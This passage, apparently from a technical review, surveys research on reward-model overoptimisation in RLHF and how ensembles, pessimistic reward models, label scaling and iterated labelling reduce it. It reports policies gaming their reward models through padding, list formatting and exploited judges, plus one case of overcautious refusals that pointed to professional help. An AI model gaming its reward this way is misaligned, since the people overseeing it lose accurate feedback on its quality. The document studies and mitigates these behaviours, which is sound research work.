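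A KL version of the algorithm could take around exp(1/β) draws to accept a response, instead of around 1/β, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. For β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws instead of about 10.

The researchers tested the algorithm on mathematics and science questions with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with ordinary responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. In each cell, the first number is for InferenceTimePessimism and the second is for best-of-n.

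| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison favours it, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but ran best-of-n with 8,192 draws throughout, which may be well past its peak. The clearest benefit is on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than not selecting at all. With Llama-RM the two methods did equally well, and switching from OASST to Llama-RM helped far more than switching algorithms. The results may also understate the benefit,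 since all three tests have right and wrong answers, and in theory best-of-n does well on such tests.

The method needs a large sample. Xu's group tried it with 64 draws on summarisation, got a low win rate and left the method out of their comparison.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust a response when their scores for it disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Only the last two remove the benefit of exploiting errors in a single model. If four models give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, the average is 2, the lowest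 score is 1, and the average minus half the variance is 0.

The experiment followed the design by Gao's group, with proxies of 44 million parameters, a gold model of 7 billion and up to 12,500 draws. With clean labels, all three ways of combining the scores reached a gold reward about 30% higher than single reward models did. When the researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels, the improvement was about 75%. Best-of-n no longer overoptimised with the two cautious methods, but it still overoptimised with the plain average when the labels were noisy. PPO continued to overoptimise without a KL penalty. With a cautious ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation with almost no loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

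The results are less impressive with human labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into several reward models. On TL;DR, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time, although they were about equally accurate on the original comparisons. With best-of-n on the same task, responses chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same human labels judged the responses, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors.

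All the reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such errors are to be expected when a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, because easily measured features, such as length and formatting, come to dominate the score.

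This may explain why ensembles did so much better in the simulated experiment. Randomly reversed labels tend to cause different errors in different models, and these cancel out. A bias in the data, or a shared way of judging unfamiliar text, affects every member alike. Similarly, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

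Ensembles also take more compute to train and run, but part of this is avoidable. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a single reward model in which three output layers share most of the computation. This model achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate models.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Instead of measuring disagreement, Xu and colleagues change the reward model itself. Many reward models fit a fixed set of comparisons about equally well, and their method, PET, looks for one that also gives low scores to the responses a policy would use to exploit it. It starts from an ordinary reward model. At each step, the program draws 64 responses to a prompt and takes the one with the highest score. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce

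score of that response − score of a reference response + β × loss on the comparisons.

The first part lowers the scores of responses that a search selects. The last part stops the reward model from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. Unlike in the standard objective, a larger β here means less caution.

The table shows win rates against human-written summaries after PPO training, with the KL divergence in brackets.

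| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse. The policy trained against it moved 114 nats from the reference and still wrote good summaries, which is more evidence that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. But its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and the standard KL penalty, so the extra training step gained little on this task. Combining the pessimistic reward model with a KL penalty was worse than using either alone.

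On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the researchers knew the true reward. PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. With best-of-64 on summarisation, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. All the policies and reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and larger reward models may leave less room for improvement.

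## How much optimisation a given number of labels supports

Ensembles and cautious selection rules make better use of a flawed reward model. More labels improve the reward model itself, so a team can optimise further before quality falls. To decide how many labels to buy, the team needs to know how much further it could optimise and how much the policy would gain.

In their experiments with a simulated human, Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of labelled comparisons, then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n and PPO. More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted labels little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved almost nothing. Above that threshold, proxies of all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally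 improved faster.

Four passes through a set of comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while one pass through four times as much data did substantially better. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. The constants a and b in the curves changed less regularly with the number of labels than with the size of the proxy, so the experiments gave no clean law for dataset size.

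### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad and colleagues derived a law from a deliberately simple model. It has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has probability p of being admissible for a given prompt, meaning that it could serve as an answer. Labellers compare M pairs from the pool. The policy then receives a prompt and uses the labels to pick an admissible response. Its gain is the average true reward of its picks minus μ, the average for a starting policy that has no information about the rewards.

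The number p roughly measures how well labels carry over between prompts. If p = 1, every compared response could answer every prompt, while if p = 0.01, only one in a hundred is useful for a given prompt.

For a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the researchers prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two halves, one for K and one for M. The first uses a general inequality: for any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy picks without regard to reward, so its rewards are normally distributed and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

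gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n came close to this limit in the earlier table.

For the second half, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are admissible. The labels carry no information about other responses, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the admissible response with the highest reward among those that labellers compared. A similar calculation shows that this reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above μ. The argument would still hold if each label revealed the exact rewards of both responses. The limit comes from the number of responses the labels cover, so labelling the same pairs more carefully can't raise it.

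Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that get fairly close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses and have labellers compare every pair among them, so 500,000 labels give a complete ranking of 1,000 responses. For each prompt, the policy draws up to exp(K) of the admissible ranked responses and returns the highest-ranked one. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is at least about

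σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M)))).

For a fixed p, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling once M is large enough. The gap can be wider at realistic sizes. For example, the two formulas differ by a factor of 2 with p = 0.01, 500,000 labels and a large K. Noisy labels lead to the same formula, because the policy then ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it won, and the resulting errors become negligible as the number of responses grows.

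### Setting the KL budget

The two limits meet where the KL budget K equals log(1 + 2pM). Below that value, only a larger budget raises the ceiling, and above it, only more labels do. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow like log(pM). The table shows where the limits meet for different amounts of data, and its last column gives the n at which best-of-n reaches that KL divergence.

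| pM | K where the limits meet (nats) | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 million |

Going from the first row to the last takes a thousand times as many labels and raises the ceiling by 38%. If p is 0.1 and a label costs $1, the bill rises from $10,000 to $10 million. Each tenfold increase in labels justifies another 2.3 nats. For best-of-n, the equivalent n grows in proportion to M, so a team that doubles its labels can double its draws.

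The rule describes how fast optimisation can grow with the number of labels, but it doesn't give a starting amount, because nobody knows p for a real task. A budget in nats for best-of-n also doesn't carry over to PPO. A team could find the best n for a small dataset by having labellers judge some of the selected responses, then raise n as it buys more labels.

Real reward models may also fall far short of the ceiling, because the formula leaves out the labels that a network needs before it can judge text. Best-of-64 has a divergence of 3.2 nats, so according to the formula, labels stop mattering once pM passes about 11, but the proxies in Gao's experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons.

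The formula also doesn't reproduce the decline that real reward models show. Its ceiling is flat once K passes the label limit, because the construction uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the labels. Optimising such a proxy too hard brings no further gain but does no harm.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the smaller proxies described in the first section. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs per prompt, so larger datasets had more prompts. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

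They fitted these peaks with curves of the form a + b × f(M), trying four functions for f. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for four of their ten settings. "Reweighting" means soft best-of-n with all 8,192 responses.

| Proxy and labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
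| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely separate √(log M) from log M. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but found no significant difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The two functions are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. When matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise.

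The choice between log M and √(log M) also matters little to someone buying labels, because under both, each further improvement of a given size costs at least twice as much as the last. Under log M, every doubling of the dataset adds the same amount. Under √(log M), the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as the doubling from 600 to 1,200.

The Bradley-Terry noise reversed about a third of the labels, but mostly in pairs with similar rewards, where a wrong label does the least damage.

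The experiments support the shape of the curve better than the reasoning behind it. All the test prompts were new, so no label covered any of the responses that best-of-n chose from, and in the model a policy gains nothing from such responses. The real proxies did well because they had learned what good answers have in common, which the model represents only through p. The researchers fitted a and b freely, so they tested neither the predicted size of the gain nor any value of p. They fitted the height of each peak but not its position, so the rule for setting K has only theoretical support. They leave human labels and policy training to future work.

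### Two assumptions behind the ceiling

The theorem assumes that the team chooses its pairs without knowing anything about the rewards, so it doesn't cover methods that use early labels to decide what to compare next. Suppose that p = 1 and labels are always right. A knockout tournament with 500,000 comparisons finds the best of 500,001 responses, which is on average about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The fixed design described above uses the same number of labels to rank 1,000 responses, the best of which is on average only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Adaptive methods have also needed far fewer labels in practice. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 simulated labels to match offline training on 200,000.

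The other assumption is that rewards are independent, so a label for one response gives no information about a similar one. Real rewards depend on shared features such as accuracy and tone. If a few features determined the reward, as in the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, a moderate number of labels would be enough to learn nearly the whole reward function, and only K would limit the gain. The slow growth in the experiments suggests that the proxies were far from learning it that fully. With shared features, adaptive methods can also use early labels to decide where to look for better responses, so they might exceed the ceiling as well as approach it more efficiently.

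### More responses and more prompts

A team can also train the policy on more prompts, or sample more responses to each prompt. Neither adds information about what labellers want, so both should eventually stop helping if labels are the limiting factor.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy of 9 billion parameters using reward models of 9 and 32 billion, both trained on the same data. They ran PPO with 1 to 16 responses per prompt and found that most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. The average score on five tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge was 50.7 before PPO. With the smaller reward model, it rose to 52.3 with four responses and 53.0 with sixteen. With the larger one, it rose to 53.5 and 53.6. The larger reward model with four responses thus produced a higher average than the smaller one with sixteen, though the smaller one gave better results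 on a test of general chat.

More prompts helped little. In runs with over 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores kept rising, but results in mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models may be limiting training. The early plateaus could mean that there were too few labels, but they don't establish this, because the labels stayed the same in all these runs.

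In a separate experiment they did vary the labels. They trained a reward model on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions, with each solution marked correct or incorrect. Five solutions to every question give 55,000 labels, as do 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. For a given number of labels, using more questions consistently gave better best-of-n results than using more solutions per question. In the theory's terms, a wider range of questions probably raises p, so M alone doesn't determine how useful a dataset is.

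Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance varied only the training prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Adding 5 million prompts to the original million brought no improvement. The researchers had a reward model compare the policy's responses with reference answers, and it rated the policy's response higher on about 90% of the new prompts. When they read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference answers and had been rated higher because the policy had exploited the reward model.

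The researchers then kept only the 10% of new prompts on which the policy scored lowest. A model of about 25 billion parameters trained on these and the original prompts kept improving after the ordinary run had levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse. They conclude that good prompts are scarce. But they had sorted the prompts by score, so a larger share also brought in prompts where the reward model was easier to exploit, and the experiment can't show whether the number of prompts or their kind made the results worse.

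Results also depended on how the answers were scored. They improved throughout training on tasks where programs checked the answers, but began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks where a reward model judged without a known correct answer. This suggests that the scores were the bottleneck in the tasks judged by the reward model, and adding prompts doesn't correct inaccurate scores.

### Which labels count

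Studies of preference datasets suggest that the value of another label depends heavily on its source. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on different fractions of four public datasets. Doubling the data from SafeRLHF raised accuracy on held-out labels from the same source by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model, and doubling the other datasets raised it less. On a broader benchmark, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Training on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results on that benchmark than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

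The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy after the researchers reversed a random 30% of the labels. They still tended to pick the right response in a pair, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, which means they were less confident. Accuracy on pairs doesn't show how well such a model would work in a search through thousands of responses.

Making a dataset much larger can leave a reward model almost no better if nobody checks the added data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected millions of comparisons from public sources, many labelled by language models. A reward model trained on 12 million extra unchecked pairs did no better than one trained on their small starting set. When human annotators and language models filtered the pairs, results kept improving as the dataset grew. With about 290,000 filtered pairs, an 8-billion-parameter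 model outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These results come from reward model benchmarks, so they don't show how much further one could safely optimise a policy against these models.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million comparisons built from users' votes on answers in the StackExchange forums. As the data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting factual errors and irrelevant answers. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, also kept improving on questions with definite answers. None improved steadily with more data on tests of subjective preference.

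The same thing happened when the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses. Results on Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, improved until the reward model had trained on about 10 million comparisons. Results on AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, peaked at 600,000. The reward model learned to choose shorter responses as training went on, and the researchers suspect that this and other preferences learned from the forums conflict with some judges' criteria. For a developer who wants to please anyone other than forum users, votes are an imperfect measure, and training on more of them can move the reward model away from the target.

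## Collecting new labels as the model changes

If a team buys all its labels before training, the labels cover responses that the policy may stop producing long before the run ends. Buying labels throughout training lets the team have people judge the policy's current outputs. Lambert lists the need for labels on current outputs as one of the two main difficulties with preference data, along with the cost and organisation of collecting it.

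The usual way to collect new labels as the model changes is iterated RLHF, which repeats a loop of sampling, labelling, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Each round adds information about what the labellers want, which online training with a fixed reward model does not.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version, which used GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters. The researchers trained a reward model before the run and retrained it 19 times as the policy wrote 2 million responses. After a fraction t of the run, they wanted to have

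N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number at the start and N the number at the end. Halfway through, this gives 75% of the additional labels, so most of them arrive early enough to affect much of the training. The program kept at least 1,000 requests open with the labellers and paused if they fell behind.

When both methods used 60,000 labels, people preferred the summaries from this method to those from offline labelling by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the two methods did equally well with 5,000 labels. The researchers warn that training runs vary a lot and that the gap in summarisation may be largely noise. Another of their results also gives reason for caution, since a policy trained with 30,000 labels beat the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%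 on the Reddit posts, and having fewer labels is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why labels on current outputs help

Suppose the first labels all compare responses of 100 to 200 words, and the longer response usually wins. The reward model learns to give one point per 100 words, which works well enough in that range. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards 600-word responses, where most of the extra length is padding. If only one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is that long, labelling 10,000 more pairs of its responses would cover about two long ones. If half of the current policy's responses are that long, labelling 1,000 pairs would cover about 1,000 long ones.

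Each of these labels can also correct the reward model strongly. The reward model gives a 600-word response 6 points and a 300-word response 3, so it predicts that labellers will choose the longer one 95% of the time. The loss is 3.05 if they choose the shorter one and 0.05 if they choose the longer one. The correction to the reward gap is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice labellers didn't make, so it is about 20 times as large when they choose the shorter response. Labels on current outputs therefore correct the reward model most strongly where the policy is exploiting its errors.

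Meta's experience with human labels suggests that reward models go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared responses by how engaging they were, and the team retrained its reward model each time a new batch of labels arrived. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on four batches from late 2024, where guessing would give 50%.

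| Last batch in the training data | September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward models did poorly on batches collected after their training. Adding the new labels to the training data made them much more accurate on those batches, without making them worse on the old ones. These labels were for the last response in an existing conversation. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on later batches was only 50% to 55%. The topics users discuss also change from month to month, so the changing policy may not explain the whole drop.

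A reward model's accuracy can also fall because the responses get better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, found that reward models were less accurate on pairs of high-scoring responses, which are rare in the original data, harder to tell apart, and close together in score. The researchers gave this as a reason to keep updating the reward model as the policy improves.

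### What new labels cannot correct

A comparison only trains the reward model on the difference between two responses. If the current policy always writes padded answers, both responses in every pair are padded, and the labels can't show that padding is bad. The GPT-2 project partly remedied this with labels it collected to track progress. Its labellers regularly chose the best of four responses, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and the team added these choices to the training data.

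The question labellers answer also matters. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or other professional help. In the data on harmful requests, labellers had picked the more harmful of two responses, which made it very difficult for the policies to learn a better reply than a refusal, such as explaining why the request was harmful. Asking labellers the same question about newer outputs would probably have changed little.

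Labels also tend to become less informative as the policy improves. Meta collected over a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in weekly batches, and the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 73% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1, so the majority of 11 votes picks it about 95% of the time. When the gap is 0.2, it wins only 55%, and reaching the same reliability takes about 270 votes.

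### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how to alternate between collecting labels and training the policy. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

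They first compared three ways of using the labels: training the reward model on the newest batch only, on all batches, or on a batch-sized sample from all of them. In each case, PPO restarted from the original fine-tuned model. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at that distance with all three methods. Pooling all the labels gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

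The value of fresh labels is clearest in the runs that trained the reward model on only the newest batch. In these runs, the fourth-round reward model started from the same network as the first-round one and learned from about as many labels, but it was much harder to exploit. The main difference was which policy had written the responses.

Pooling probably worked better because it gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round. The old labels also remain useful when the policy restarts, because during retraining it again produces kinds of response that earlier batches covered. The advantage might be smaller with larger batches, since a single batch here was only about half the minimum that reward models needed in the experiments by Gao's group. The team has already paid for the old labels, so pooling only adds training time for the reward model.

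Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their parameters. With the smaller reward models, these methods did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the labels. These two methods require running every past reward model during training.

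Where the policy starts each round made a large difference. Restarting from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, although it throws away the previous round's training. Continuing from the latest policy worked badly. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had become much less varied, which left reinforcement learning with little to choose between. A compromise set the new starting parameters to

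(1 − η) × previous starting parameters + η × trained parameters,

with η between 0 and 1. Policies that started this way improved from round to round on average but did not catch up with restarting, and the method couldn't rescue runs that had badly overoptimised. A better reward model therefore doesn't automatically repair a policy that a worse one has damaged.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. Even the later reward models diverged from the gold model when the policy moved far enough. Wolf and colleagues connect this to a theorem about models that influence their own future data. Retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO doesn't guarantee this condition, since a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy.

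The policy was small, and the KL penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that runs could go far past the peak. A team that stops each round earlier would have less damage to undo, so continuing from the latest policy may be less risky.

### Updating after every 64 labels

A round in the Wolf experiments used 1,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested rounds of only 64. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It chose between responses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts, each used for one label, and compared four methods:

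- **Offline:** The starting model writes all the pairs. The researchers train a reward model on the labels and then train the policy against it.
- **Periodic:** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, they train a new reward model on all the labels so far and a new policy from the starting model. This policy writes the next pairs.
- **Online:** After each batch of 64 labels, they make a small update to the existing reward model and policy.
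- **Information-directed exploration:** This works like the online method, but the program picks the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

The periodic method is similar to the most reliable recipe in Wolf's experiments, which was to pool the labels and restart the policy. Shorter periods improve the results but require more training from scratch, which the online method avoids.

For each labelled prompt, the online method generates 16 responses and sends two of them, chosen at random, to the simulator. After updating the reward model, it trains the policy on the labelled pair and on the responses with the highest and lowest scores. It then trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to 64 more prompts that have no labels. Each batch of 64 labels comes with 2,048 generated responses, so the method saves labels partly by using many reward-model scores, which are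 easier to get.

The policy update also works on pairs. Let p be the reward model's probability that response Y beats response Y′. The program changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to

p − 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. It then treats Y′ in the same way, with the roles reversed. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters. With p = 0.7 and no nudge, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2. An ε of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15.

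Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change works. One possibility is that pushing down a sampled response moves probability to text that nobody sampled or scored, much as happens with DPO, while the nudge moves it towards text that the policy has produced. If the responses were exact random draws from the policy, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average. But the program samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step and trains largely on the best and worst responses, so the nudge's effect may not average out to zero.

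The researchers also tried updating the policy from the labels without a reward model. The best version they found improved somewhat on offline training but did much worse than the online method. This fits Swamy and colleagues' argument that learning to judge responses takes fewer labels than learning to write responses.

To choose informative pairs, the exploration method adds 100 small networks to the reward model, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each network has a fixed random part and a trained part, so their outputs for a response differ until training on labels makes them converge. The program can form 120 pairs from 16 responses. Each network estimates the probability that one response in a pair beats the other, and the program sends the pair with the largest variance in these estimates to the simulator.

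If the networks all put that probability at 50%, they all predict that the labeller has no clear preference, and the variance is zero. If half of them estimate 10% and the other half 90%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label helps to show which half is right. One prompt asked whether a comment on water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair for this prompt was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

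### A measured gain and a projected one

All three methods that used new labels did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The researchers saved the offline policy regularly and kept the best version, so its weaker result isn't just due to training for too long. The tenfold gain comes from the combination of frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs.

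The paper also reports a thousandfold gain, but this is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's results with the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Extending the curves, they estimate that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. That takes the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

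Small errors in the fit have a large effect when extrapolated this far. Suppose exploration with exactly 20,000 labels matches offline training with exactly 200,000, and the projection for 1 million labels is right. The exponent b must then be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the offline exponent were 10% larger, the projected gain would fall from 1,000 to about 460. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for labels chosen in advance rises very slowly, which gives some reason to expect the gap to widen. But the experiment gives no direct evidence for a gain near a thousandfold.

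The measured gain depends on the simulator, which both supplied the labels and judged the trained policies. A policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score higher for it, and frequent corrections from the simulator make those quirks easier to learn. The result therefore shows how efficiently the method learned the simulator's preferences. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the policy so that its choices would be complex, like people's, but they did not test the method with human labellers.

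### Learning from written feedback

An expert who has read a long response carefully can give more feedback than a preference between two responses. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written critiques to update a weak grader on two tasks that no program can check. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment.

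The expert was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each response and scored the response from 0 to 100. The weak grader was a copy of the policy (the model being trained), prompted with grading instructions. The basic method is to train the policy against the weak grader until the expert's scores begin to fall, collect new critiques of the policy's current responses, use them to improve the grader, and repeat.

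Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. For stories this took about 150,000 expert judgements, far more than a human expert could give. Ye and Benton treat this improvement as the full performance gap and measure how much of it each method recovers with fewer expert judgements. The table also shows how many times fewer expert judgements the updated graders needed.

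| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with updated written instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, smaller budget | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned grader, larger budget | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The second method uses the critiques to write a grading rubric for the weak grader. This helped with the stories, although most of the gain came before the second update. On the research plans, it did no better than the original grader, which was already fairly good. Putting examples of the expert's grading in a shared prompt helped even less. With separate examples for each story prompt, the grader recovered about 35% of the gap, but this required around 5,000 expert judgements.

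Most of the expert's work in the rubric experiments went into testing, since each rubric drew on only about ten critiques. To choose the best of many candidate rubrics, the researchers compared each rubric's scores with the expert's on 800 stories or 960 plans. They also collected 100 judgements every 50 training steps to see whether the policy was still improving. These checks mattered because the researchers, like Wolf and colleagues, found overoptimisation difficult to reverse.

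Fine-tuning the grader on the critiques worked much better but required more critiques at the start. Training on a small number made the story grader agree less with the expert than before, and a clear improvement required thousands. For the smallest story budget, the researchers started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 steps. For the largest, they started with 20,000 and added 10,000 after every 800 steps. These graders were robust enough that the researchers could update them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

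Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest budget allowed. Each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert, but each time the policy overoptimised within 200 steps. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores, recovering about 80% of the gap on the smallest budget.

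The critiques seem to carry the useful information, but some of the difference may come from reasoning, because graders trained on critiques write out their reasoning before giving a score, while the grader trained on scores outputs a number directly. A written critique also takes a person much longer than a score, so using critiques may reduce hours of work by less than it reduces the number of judgements.

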